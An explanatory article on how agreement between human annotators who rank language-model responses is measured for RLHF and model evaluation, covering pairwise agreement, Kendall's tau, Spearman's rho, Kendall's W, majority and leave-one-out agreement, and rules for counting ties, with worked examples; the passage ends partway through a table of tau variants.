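# Inter-rater agreement when people rank model responses

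## What is measured when several people rank the same model responses?

Inter-rater agreement is how closely people's judgements match when they judge the same things separately. In research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, people usually judge responses, which are the texts that one or more models write in answer to a user's prompt. A company or research group hires annotators, also called raters or labelers, to rank several responses to each prompt from best to worst. When at least two annotators have ranked the same responses, the researchers can measure how closely their rankings match.

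The rankings matter because developers train models on them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. First, developers train a language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Next, they use human comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, in effect an estimate of how much people would like that response. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. The reward model replaces the annotators in that last stage, after its training has resolved their disagreements one way or the other. The usual mathematics treats their disagreement as noise around one fixed preference.

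The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected", so that it scores the chosen response higher. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. An annotator's opinion that a response is good is therefore of little use here without a comparison to another response. The chosen response may even be wrong, as long as the annotator thought the other one was worse.

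### From a ranking to response pairs

If an annotator ranks four responses to the same prompt in the order W, X, Y, Z, the ranking contains six judgements: W above X, W above Y, W above Z, X above Y, X above Z and Y above Z. Each judgement compares two responses to the same prompt, called a response pair. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 response pairs (8 + 7 + ... + 1), so going from four responses to nine slightly more than doubles the reading but produces six times as many pairs. This makes rankings attractive to anyone who pays annotators by the hour, and it is why Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank between four and nine responses at once.

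But the 36 pairs are not independent, because the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking determine all the others. An annotator who moves one response from the top of nine to the bottom reverses eight pairs. When Ouyang's team shuffled all the pairs into one training dataset as if each were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They instead trained the model on all the pairs from a prompt together.

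Researchers also use response pairs to score models. They collect responses from several models to the same prompts and count how often annotators prefer each model's responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which studies how much such scores depend on who the annotators are, takes the majority label for each item (the order that most annotators chose). It then averages each model's credit over the comparisons in which the model appears and ranks the models by that average to form a leaderboard.

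An annotator pair is two annotators whose rankings of the same responses are compared. Suppose Ana ranks the four responses W, X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them W, Y, X, Z. They order five of the six response pairs the same way and disagree on X and Y. If Chloe also ranks the responses, there are three annotator pairs (Ana and Ben, Ana and Chloe, Ben and Chloe). Each annotator pair is compared on six response pairs, which makes 18 comparisons for a single prompt.

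Agreement can be measured only when several annotators judge the same responses. Often they do not, because a second opinion on the same responses costs as much as a first opinion on new ones. In PRISM, a collection of human feedback, each conversation has one participant, so *Whose Gold?* could not compute agreement from it. The same study notes that few preference datasets have several annotators per item and keep each annotator's labels. Some teams therefore measure agreement on a sample. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, did so on 300 randomly chosen prompts.

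### Other ways of collecting the same judgements

Many studies that report agreement don't collect full rankings. The simplest alternative is a single comparison of two responses. TaP's annotators could choose A, B, or a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these scales to "chosen" and "rejected" before they train a reward model, which discards the extra detail.

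In another format, annotators pick the best and the worst of several responses. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, point out that with four items, these two choices give the order of five of the six pairs. If W is best and Z is worst, then W beats the other three, and X and Y both beat Z. The order of X and Y is unknown because annotators weren't asked to compare them, which is different from judging them equal. The two choices may not be equally reliable. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), people agreed more about the worst of four texts than about the best, though the researchers attributed this to their particular data.

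Some projects ask annotators only for the best response. Annotators for *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, saw five responses per prompt and picked the one they liked most. This gives a preference for four of the ten response pairs, the ones that include the chosen response.

Finally, annotators can score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and the researchers turn the scores into an order. Equal scores become ties, which are unavoidable with nine responses and five possible scores. Annotators also use scales differently, so one person's 7 out of 9 may be another's 8. Even the same person's ratings vary. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked workers to rate the same word or phrase again, minutes to days later, the rating changed in 37% of cases. With the same total number of annotations, choosing the best and worst items gave a more reproducible order than rating them did. The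 experiment measured how positive or negative single words and short phrases are, so its results only suggest what might happen with page-long chatbot answers.

The table counts how many response pairs one annotator puts in a strict order under each format.

| What the annotator does | With 4 responses (6 pairs) | With 9 responses (36 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks them all, without ties | 6 | 36 |
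| Picks the best and the worst | 5 | 15 |
| Picks the best only | 3 | 8 |
| Scores each from 1 to 5 | at most 6 | at most 32 |
| Compares just two of them | 1 | 1 |

### Reliability and validity

Interpreting an agreement figure requires distinguishing reliability from validity. Reliability is the extent to which other annotators, or the same annotators on another day, would make the same judgements. Validity is the extent to which the judgements measure what people take them to measure.

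Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. When people lift a small tin and a large tin of equal weight, they tend to say the small one is heavier. Psychologists have studied this size-weight illusion for more than 130 years, and *Size, weight, and expectations* calls it "extremely robust": it occurs even when people lift the objects by strings and pulleys and can judge their size only by eye. According to *Low-level sensory processes play a more crucial role than high-level cognitive ones*, people still feel the difference after repeated lifting, even when they know the weights are equal. People comparing the tins would therefore largely agree on the wrong answer, and would probably give it again next week. A common explanation is that we judge weight against what we expect, and we all expect big things to be heavy, in which case the judges agree because they share a misleading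 expectation.

There is no independent measure of how helpful a chatbot's answer is, and agreement between raters cannot simply take the place of one. Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who had no independent measure of sentiment either, reasoned that if repeated independent annotations give similar scores, one can be confident that the scores capture the true ones. The example of the tins shows that judgments can agree and still be wrong. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures in language research, James (2026) takes the stricter view that agreement shows how consistently annotators apply a scheme but does not establish that they are measuring the right thing. He adds that low agreement may come from real ambiguity in the material rather than careless work.

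Agreement between annotators also covers only part of reliability, because it doesn't measure how often one person gives the same judgement on seeing the same responses again. Researchers usually call this self-consistency test–retest or intra-annotator agreement, and measuring it requires the same annotators to repeat their judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days.

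### Why researchers report agreement, and which figure they mean

One use of measuring agreement is to test the instructions. If they leave open whether a friendly answer with a small mistake should rank above a curt but correct one, each annotator will decide alone and their rankings will diverge. According to James, low agreement may mean that the instructions are under-specified or that annotators had too little training, but it may also mean that the task is subjective. A team cannot determine which of these applies from the agreement figure alone.

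Teams also use agreement to choose their annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors partly by comparing each candidate's rankings with their own and looking for roughly 75% agreement. Kiritchenko and Mohammad dropped any worker who scored below 70% on check questions that the researchers had answered themselves. Such screening removes people who click at random, but it can also remove people who disagree with the researchers for good reasons. The remaining annotators will probably agree with each other more than an unscreened group would.

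Researchers also use agreement to defend a dataset after collecting it. The IndoPref paper, for example, presents high coefficients between its two groups of annotators as evidence that its dataset is reliable. But those coefficients measure agreement on ratings of relevance and fluency. Picking a favourite is a different judgement, so they don't directly show how reliable the dataset's "most preferred" picks are.

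More recently, researchers have used agreement between people as a standard for automated judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people. In TaP, human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and the paper treats similar or higher agreement between humans and models as evidence that the models' labels reflect human preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 response pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls that figure a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, which seems too strong. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a model that always gave the majority label would match the majority every time and an individual expert about 86% of the time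 (57.8% plus two thirds of 42.2%).

The 71.4% is the raw share of cases in which two experts chose the same response. The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, calculated from the same labels. Kappa adjusts for chance by rescaling agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Either number could appear in an abstract as "inter-annotator agreement".

"Agreement of 0.75" is therefore ambiguous unless the source names the measure. If it is a raw share and there are no ties, two annotators order three out of four response pairs the same way. If it is a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, they order seven out of eight pairs the same way, again assuming no ties. A kappa of 0.75 also means seven out of eight if they would agree on half the pairs by chance. A correlation between scores is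 an even looser measure of agreement because, as James notes, two annotators' scores can correlate perfectly even when one consistently scores higher than the other.

Raw agreement shares also depend on what researchers count as a match. If Ana calls response A "much better" and Ben calls it "slightly better", they agree on direction but not strength. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counts only direction when it compares participants' answers with their earlier ones. If a match required the same point on the five-point scale, the share for the same answers would be equal or lower.

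## How is pairwise agreement calculated for several annotators?

Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs that two annotators put in the same order. With more than two annotators, researchers work out that share for every annotator pair and take the average. If everyone gives a full ranking without ties, the calculation has five steps:

1. List the response pairs for a prompt. K responses make K(K−1)/2 of them.
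2. For each annotator, note which response in each pair ranks higher.
3. For each annotator pair, count the response pairs on which both annotators chose the same response, and divide by the number of response pairs.
4. Average these shares over the annotator pairs. If there are m annotators, there are m(m−1)/2 annotator pairs.
5. Do the same for every prompt, and average over the prompts.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rank four responses, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. Ana's order is ABCD, Ben's is ACBD and Chloe's is BADC. The table lists which response each person ranks higher in each pair.

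| Response pair | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Matching annotator pairs, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | B | 1 |
| A and C | A | A | A | 3 |
| A and D | A | A | A | 3 |
| B and C | B | C | B | 1 |
| B and D | B | B | B | 3 |
| C and D | C | C | D | 1 |

Ana and Ben match on five of the six response pairs, Ana and Chloe on four, and Ben and Chloe on three. These matches are 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50 of the pairs, which average 0.67. The last column of the table adds up to 12 matches out of 18 comparisons, which is also 0.67.

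Working row by row is quicker when there are many annotators. If p of the m annotators prefer one response and the rest prefer the other, the number of matching annotator pairs is p(p−1)/2 + (m−p)(m−p−1)/2. If seven of ten annotators prefer the same response, 21 + 3 = 24 of the 45 pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.53. People used to reading majorities may find pairwise figures surprisingly low, since seven to three seems like a fairly clear preference.

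The method also works when annotators sort items into classes instead of ranking them. In a question from the University of Cambridge's *Computer Science Tripos Part IA* (2023), an undergraduate exam, three annotators sort eight items into four classes, and students must calculate raw agreement from the pairwise agreement. Nine of the 24 comparisons match, so the agreement is 0.38. The name for this measure varies. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses "pairwise accuracy" for the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way, but it ranks whole models rather than responses to one prompt.

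In the example, all three annotators agree about A and C, A and D, and B and D. They disagree only about responses that are next to each other in Ana's ranking, as one would expect if responses of similar quality are harder to put in order. The choice of responses therefore affects the result. Suppose the researchers add a fifth response, E, which is gibberish, and everyone ranks it last. This adds four unanimous response pairs, so 24 of 30 comparisons now match. Pairwise agreement rises from 0.67 to 0.80, even though the annotators rank the other four responses in the same order as before.

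*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports this effect in real data. Its main results cover six systems, several similar in quality. When the researchers kept only three, one strong, one middling and one weak, agreement was substantially higher. Two studies with equally careful annotators can therefore report quite different agreement figures because one compared more closely matched models.

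### Kendall's tau and the coefficient of agreement u

A response pair is concordant if two annotators order it the same way and discordant if they order it in opposite ways. Kendall's tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 for Ana and Ben, (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 for Ana and Chloe, and (3 − 3)/6 = 0 for Ben and Chloe. The average pairwise agreement for the three annotators is the mean of these values, 0.33.

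Without ties, tau contains the same information as pairwise agreement. Call the agreement between two annotators p. Every response pair that isn't concordant must be discordant, so the discordant share is 1 − p, and

tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

In *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, Abdi (2007) explains this in terms of probability. Tau is the chance that two judges put a randomly chosen pair of objects in the same order, minus the chance that they don't. In his example, two experts rank four wines and disagree about one pair, so tau is 0.67, the same as for Ana and Ben. The formula also holds for averages, since doubling every share and subtracting one does the same to their mean. Here the mean share is 0.67, so the mean tau is 2 × 0.67 − 1 = 0.33. Adding one to tau and halving the result gives the share again.

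The number of discordant pairs is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Ana's ranking becomes Ben's with one swap (B and C) and Chloe's with two (A and B, then C and D). Swaps at the top and bottom count the same, so Ana and Chloe's disagreement about which response is best lowers tau as much as their disagreement about which is worst. A developer who only wants to know the best response may care much more about the top of the ranking, and then neither tau nor pairwise agreement is quite the right measure.

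In 1940 Kendall and B. Babington Smith proposed a coefficient of agreement, u, for any number of judges who compare things two at a time. Its ingredients are the counts in the last column of the table. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), an augmented-reality study, gives the formula for people choosing between colours. In terms of responses, it is

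u = 2 × matches / (annotator pairs × response pairs) − 1.

In the example, u = 2 × 12/18 − 1 = 0.33. Because u is twice the pairwise agreement minus one, it equals the mean tau when all annotators give full rankings without ties.

Unlike tau, u doesn't require rankings. It still works if an annotator who compares responses two at a time prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking could express. But u requires complete data. Software documentation from the University of Tübingen says u assumes that every pair has the same number of observations and that each judge judges each pair only once. Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired rankings* notes that u also works for rankings but needs a different significance test. This is probably because the comparisons within a ranking aren't independent.

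With more than two annotators, u cannot reach −1 and pairwise agreement cannot reach 0. Two annotators can rank the responses in exactly opposite orders, which gives a pairwise agreement of 0. With three, at least two must agree on any given response pair, so at least one of the three annotator pairs matches. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels to be placed, explains that u is lowest when the participants split as evenly as possible on every pair. The minimum u is −1/(m−1) for an even number of annotators, m, and −1/m for an odd number. The lowest possible pairwise agreement is therefore 0.33 for three or four annotators, 0.40 for five and 0.44 for ten, and it approaches 0.50 as the number grows. A figure of 0.45 among ten annotators is close to the minimum, though it might look like moderate agreement.

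### Spearman's correlation and Kendall's W

Other statistics use each response's position in the ranking. Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, starts from the difference d between the ranks that two annotators give the same response. Without ties, it is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K(K² − 1)).

Ana ranks B second and C third, and Ben ranks them the other way round. The squared differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Ana and Chloe differ by one place on all four responses, so their rho is 0.60. For Ben and Chloe, the squared differences add up to 10 and rho is 0. The mean rho is 0.47, compared with a mean tau of 0.33.

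Because rho squares the differences, it depends on how far each response moves as well as on how many pairs change order. Ana's ABCD has three discordant pairs with CBAD and three with DABC, so tau is 0 both times. But rho is 0.20 for CBAD and −0.20 for DABC, where D has moved from last place to first. Readers therefore can't work out pairwise agreement from a reported Spearman correlation alone.

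Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, measures agreement among all the annotators at once. It is based on the sum of the ranks that each response receives:

- A: 1 + 1 + 2 = 4
- B: 2 + 3 + 1 = 6
- C: 3 + 2 + 4 = 9
- D: 4 + 4 + 3 = 11

If the annotators had no preferences in common, the sums would all be close to their mean of 7.5. If the annotators agreed perfectly, the sums would be 3, 6, 9 and 12. W compares the actual spread with this maximum. Let S be the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, which here is 12.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 12.25 = 29. Then

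W = 12S / (m²(K³ − K)) = 348/540 = 0.64.

With perfect agreement S would be 45, and 29/45 is again 0.64.

W and the mean Spearman correlation can be converted into each other. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Two effect sizes* gives the formula, which in the notation used here is mean rho = (mW − 1)/(m − 1). For the example, the mean rho is (3 × 0.644 − 1)/2 = 0.47, the same as the mean of the three correlations.

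The conversion also shows that when the mean correlation between annotators is zero, W is 1/m rather than 0, which is 0.50 for two annotators, 0.33 for three and 0.20 for five. A W of 0.33 would therefore be no evidence of agreement among three annotators, but some evidence of it among five. People often describe W = 0 as no agreement and W = 1 as complete agreement, which is true but leaves out this dependence on the number of annotators.

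The table shows the results for Ana, Ben and Chloe, along with the lowest value each statistic could take for three rankings of four responses. The highest possible value is always 1.

| Statistic | Value in the example | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mean Kendall's tau, and u | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| Kendall's W | 0.64 | 0.02 |

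Pairwise agreement and W happen to be close in this case, but they measure different things, and no general rule converts one into the other. Pairwise agreement is the easiest for most readers to interpret because it shows how often two people would make the same choice, although it doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

### Averaging over prompts

When prompts have different numbers of responses, researchers must decide how much weight to give each prompt. Suppose two annotators rank nine responses to one prompt and agree on 27 of the 36 response pairs (0.75). On another prompt, with four responses, they agree on 3 of 6 pairs (0.50). Averaging the two prompts' scores gives 0.63. Pooling all the pairs gives 30 of 42, or 0.71, because the nine-response prompt then counts six times as much as the other.

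This case occurs in practice, since labelers for Ouyang and colleagues ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. The pooled figure is the chance that two annotators agree on a response pair drawn at random from the whole dataset. The average over prompts is the chance that they agree on a pair drawn at random from a randomly chosen prompt. Pooling therefore suits describing a training set in which every response pair has the same weight. Averaging over prompts seems better for estimating how far people agree about responses to a typical prompt, because it gives each prompt the same weight regardless of how many responses the researchers happened to collect for it.

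The choice of method hardly matters if agreement is about the same for long and short rankings, and it makes no difference when every prompt has the same number of response pairs and the same annotators. If these vary, a paper should state which method it used, and it can report both in one more line.

The same problem arises when prompts have different numbers of annotators. Three annotators make three pairs and six make fifteen, so if researchers pool every comparison, a prompt with six annotators counts five times as much as a prompt with three. This could bias the result. If a team sent a prompt to three more people whenever the original three disagreed, pooling would give the most weight to the most contentious prompts and make the dataset look less reliable than it is. Averaging within each prompt first, as in the five steps, avoids this.

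### Annotators who share only some prompts

In large projects, few annotators see every prompt. Researchers can still calculate each annotator pair's agreement on the prompts both people ranked, but they again need to choose weights. Say Ana and Ben share 40 prompts and have an agreement of 0.80, Ana and Chloe share five and have an agreement of 0.60, and Ben and Chloe share none. If all the prompts have the same number of responses, weighting the two pairs equally gives an average of 0.70, while weighting each pair by its number of shared prompts gives 0.78. Because the 0.60 is based on only five prompts, there is a reason to prefer the second method, or at least to report how many prompts each pair shared.

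Ben and Chloe's agreement is unknown rather than zero, so the pair should be left out of the average. *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026), which evaluates machine translation, leaves cells blank in its chart of annotator agreement where two people had no text in common. For each pair with shared passages, the paper's formula adds up the scores that each person gave to each of ten translation systems on those passages, then correlates the two sets of totals. This measures agreement about which systems are better overall, but it can hide disagreement about individual passages. If Ana prefers one system on the odd-numbered passages and Ben prefers it on the even-numbered ones, their totals could be identical even though they never agreed on a passage.

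In the University of Cambridge exam, students must explain why it would be a problem to fill gaps by treating two extra annotators as one person, when one joined late and the other stopped early because of illness. One reason is that the two may have different standards, so the combined annotator's standards would change partway through. Another is that where both judged an item, the proposal discards one judgement at random, which removes the evidence of whether they agreed.

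Sometimes no two annotators judge the same items, so pairwise agreement cannot be calculated. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) had five students compare short replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. A language model had written 130 replies to each claim, which makes 8,385 possible pairs. Each student judged 170 of them, and no two students saw the same pair. This covered as many pairs as possible for the money.

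The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each student's choices, which estimates a quality score for every reply from its wins and losses and the strength of the replies it was compared with. They then ranked the replies by these scores and calculated W across the five rankings, using only the replies that all five students had seen. The mean W was 0.33. By the conversion above, this is a mean Spearman correlation of about 0.16, which is weak. The correlation was 0.22 for persuasiveness and 0.05 for how likely people would be to share the reply.

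Kronfeld and colleagues argue that W understates the true agreement because each student saw a given reply only two or three times. They are probably right, since a score based on so few comparisons is mostly noise, but the data don't show how much higher the true figure is. If all five students had judged 30 pairs in common, the researchers could have measured agreement directly, though the number of different pairs for each claim would have fallen from 850 to 730.

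### Agreement with the majority

Some studies compare each annotator with the group instead of with one other person. This usually gives higher figures, partly because a group's verdict is less erratic than one person's and partly because the annotator may have helped determine it. In the example, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, so the majority order is ABCD. Ana matches it on all six response pairs, Ben on five and Chloe on four. Agreement with the majority is therefore 15 out of 18, or 0.83, compared with 0.67 for pairwise agreement. With three annotators and no ties, agreement with the majority cannot be lower than 0.67, because at least two of the three are always in the majority.

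The same thing happens with averages of scores. In *LongWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating web pages, the correlations between three annotators' scores were 0.78 to 0.85, and each annotator's correlation with the average of all three was 0.92 to 0.95. The paper takes the increase as a sign that averaging removes individual noise. Averaging does that, but the increase is poor evidence of it, because each annotator's own scores make up a third of the average. If the three sets of scores have the same spread, the correlations between annotators imply correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the average, almost exactly what the paper reports. Even if the three sets were uncorrelated, each would have a correlation of 0.58 with the average.

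Leave-one-out agreement avoids this by comparing each annotator with the majority of the others. In *HREF*, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four judgements on each of 1,752 response pairs. They checked whether each judgement matched the most common answer among the other three, then averaged the results across the four annotators. If there was no single most common answer, which could happen because annotators could choose "tie", the researchers picked one of the leading answers at random. Agreement among the human annotators was 67.0%.

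This is still a different statistic from pairwise agreement. The table gives both for four annotators who each choose one of two responses.

| How the four annotators split | Pairwise agreement | Leave-one-out agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

When four annotators split three to one, each of the three in the majority matches the majority of the others, and the dissenter doesn't. When they split two to two, nobody matches, because setting aside any one person leaves a majority on the other side. Leave-one-out agreement can therefore be higher or lower than pairwise agreement on a given response pair, but over a whole dataset it will usually be higher. For example, if every annotator independently picks the better response 80% of the time, two annotators agree 68% of the time, and one annotator agrees with the majority of three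 others 74% of the time. With only three annotators, the two measures have the same expected value if a coin toss decides whenever the two others disagree about a pair.

Converting one average into the other also requires knowing how often each split occurred. Ignoring ties, a leave-one-out figure of 67% is compatible with pairwise agreement anywhere from 48% (mostly three-to-one splits) to 78% (only unanimous and even splits). HREF's 67.0% therefore doesn't show that its annotators agreed less than the experts who judged research reports, whose pairwise agreement was 71.4%.

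Leave-one-out agreement is useful for comparing people with automated judges because it tests both in the same way. Lyu and colleagues compared each automated judge with the same groups of three people. Their best method, which used different techniques for different kinds of task, scored 69.4%, slightly above the human score of 67.0%. As with the research reports, an automated judge can score higher than individual people by consistently giving the majority's answer.

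## How are tied and unranked pairs counted?

The calculations above mostly assume that every annotator puts every response pair in a strict order. Real rankings often leave some pairs tied or unranked. A tie is a judgement that neither response is better, while an unranked pair has no judgement, perhaps because the annotator skipped it, ran out of time or never received the question. If Ana calls responses B and C equal while Ben prefers B, their opinions differ a little, but if nobody asked Ana about B and C, we can't measure whether she and Ben agree on that pair.

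Data files can obscure the difference between tied and unranked pairs. Suppose an annotator picks A as the best of four responses and the file records the ranks 1, 2, 2 and 2. A reader will probably take this for a three-way tie for second place, although the annotator gave no opinion on how B, C and D compare.

Ties can also mean different things. Corsi and Urbano (2024) describe two views of ties in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, a paper about comparing ranked lists such as search results. On one view, tied items really share a place, like two athletes who both finish second. On the other, which they call the traditional view in statistics, there is a strict order but the measurements are too coarse or noisy to reveal it. Annotators use a "tie" button for both kinds. One annotator presses it because two answers give the same correct date in almost the same words, and another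 because she can't follow either of two long answers about tax law. The second tie is closer to an unranked pair because, unlike the first, it isn't evidence about the responses.

### How partial orders arise

A ranking that orders some response pairs and leaves others tied or unranked is a partial order. Annotators can produce one whenever the instructions allow ties. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, for example, experts gave gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports, and ties were allowed.

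When people score responses, two responses tie if they get the same score. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) study how well automatic scores for machine translations match human scores, which expert translators produce by marking errors. In their data, two translations of the same passage had equal human scores in 53% of pairs for English to German, 44% for English to Russian and 42% for Chinese to English. Most of these ties were between translations with no errors. The researchers expect more ties as translation systems improve, and the same may happen with chatbots on easy prompts.

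Researchers can also create ties afterwards by treating close scores as equal. Deutsch and colleagues point out that the results may not fit into any overall ranking. If scores that differ by one point or less count as tied, a response scoring 2 ties with both a 1 and a 3, but the 3 still beats the 1. People who compare responses two at a time can produce similar inconsistencies, because two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

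Pairs usually go unranked because the format doesn't ask for a full ranking. Picking only a favourite leaves most pairs unranked, while picking the best and worst of four leaves only the two middle responses without an order. The data then doesn't record whether the annotator strongly preferred one of those two or found them equal.

Annotators also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings two at a time, and each expert's share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Experts who tied more often agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. Frequent ties may also provide less information about an expert's own ranking, making estimates of it noisier. There is little reason to expect people who judge text to use ties more uniformly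 than people who judge paintings.

### Three rules for counting ties

Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, classify a pair of responses by taking the difference between their ranks for each annotator and multiplying the two annotators' differences. The pair is concordant if the product is positive and discordant if it is negative. If the product is zero, at least one annotator tied the two responses. Tied pairs divide further into those that only one annotator tied and those that both did.

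Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rank the same four responses again, with ties allowed. Ana's order is still ABCD. Ben previously put C just ahead of B but now ties them, so his ranking is A, then B and C, then D. Chloe previously put B just ahead of A but now ties them, and she ranks D third and C last. For each pair of responses, the table shows each person's choice and classifies the three comparisons between annotators.

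| Response pair | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Concordant | Discordant | Tied by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | tie | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | A | A | A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | A | A | A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | B | tie | B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B and D | B | B | B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | C | C | D | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 12 | 2 | 4 |

There are three common ways to turn these 18 comparisons into a share:

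- Drop every comparison in which either annotator tied. Of the 14 that remain, 12 match, so agreement is 0.86.
- Give half credit when only one annotator tied, and full credit when both did. Agreement is (12 + 4 × ½)/18 = 0.78.
- Require an exact match among three answers: "first better", "second better" and "tie". Agreement is 12/18 = 0.67.

The annotators' opinions are the same in all three cases, so the whole difference between 0.67 and 0.86 comes from the rule.

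When the three annotators had to give strict rankings, their agreement was also 0.67. Allowing ties turned four of their six disagreements into one-sided ties, which an exact-match rule still counts as disagreements. A researcher who dropped the ties would see agreement rise from 0.67 to 0.86 and might conclude that the new instructions had made the annotators much more consistent.

The next table gives the results for each annotator pair.

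| Annotator pair | Ties dropped | Half credit | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All 18 comparisons pooled | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Dropping ties leaves five comparisons for Ana and Ben, five for Ana and Chloe, and four for Ben and Chloe. Because these counts differ, averaging the three pairs' agreement shares gives 0.85, while pooling the comparisons gives 0.86. The gap could be much larger in a project where some annotators tie far more often than others. With half credit or exact matching, every pair of annotators keeps all six comparisons, so the two averages are equal.

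### Half credit in practice

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, used half credit in their evaluation of Tülu, a family of openly available language models. Their 18 annotators, researchers and university students, chose among five options: either response could be "clearly" or "slightly" better, or the two could be tied. Wang and colleagues merged "clearly" and "slightly", which left three possible answers. Two annotators judged each of about 120 examples. Each example received one point if they agreed, half a point if exactly one of them chose a tie, and nothing otherwise. The resulting "tie-discounted accuracy" was 0.72.

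Readers can't compare that figure with an exact-match figure without knowing how common one-sided ties were. If there were none, exact-match agreement would also be 0.72. At the other extreme, if the two annotators never chose opposite responses, 44% of the examples would be exact matches and 56% one-sided ties, since 0.44 plus half of 0.56 is 0.72. The actual exact-match agreement is presumably somewhere between 0.44 and 0.72.

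A reported agreement figure can also be inconsistent with the stated counting rule. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* reports 55.0% agreement when one-sided ties count as disagreements and 82.9% when they get half credit. Even if all of the remaining 45% were one-sided ties, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from a more generous rule or an error.

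Ronald Fagin and colleagues measure the distance between two partial rankings by adding up penalties, a method that covers both half credit and exact matching. A discordant pair adds 1, and a pair that both annotators order the same way or both tie adds 0. A pair that only one annotator ties adds p, a number from 0 to 1 that the researcher chooses. Dividing the total by the number of response pairs and subtracting the result from 1 gives an agreement share. Setting p to 1 gives exact matching, and setting it to ½ gives half credit. With p = 0, a one-sided tie counts as full agreement, and the example's figure would be 16/18 = 0.89. No value of p reproduces the dropping rule in general, because dropping pairs also changes the denominator.

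Setting p below ½ breaks a basic rule of distance, that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Suppose one annotator prefers A, another prefers B and a third ties them. The first two are at distance 1 from each other, and each is at distance p from the third. The detour through the third annotator has length 2p, so 2p must be at least 1. With p = 0, the third annotator would agree perfectly with two people who completely disagree with each other.

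### Versions of Kendall's tau

Rank correlations also need a rule for ties, and several versions of Kendall's tau differ only in that rule. Let C and D be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ and T₂ the numbers of pairs that only the first or only the second annotator tied, and T₁₂ the number that both tied. The total number of response pairs is N = C + D + T₁ + T₂ + T₁₂. The table gives four formulas and their values for the three annotator pairs. The last formula is the accuracy measure that Deutsch and colleagues propose, the share of response pairs that both annotators order the same way or both tie. It ranges from 0 to 1, while the others range from −1 to 1.

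| Statistic | Formula | Ana and Ben | Ana and Chloe | Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (C − D)/N | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Tau-b | (C − D)/√((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)) | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | (C − D)/(C + D) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
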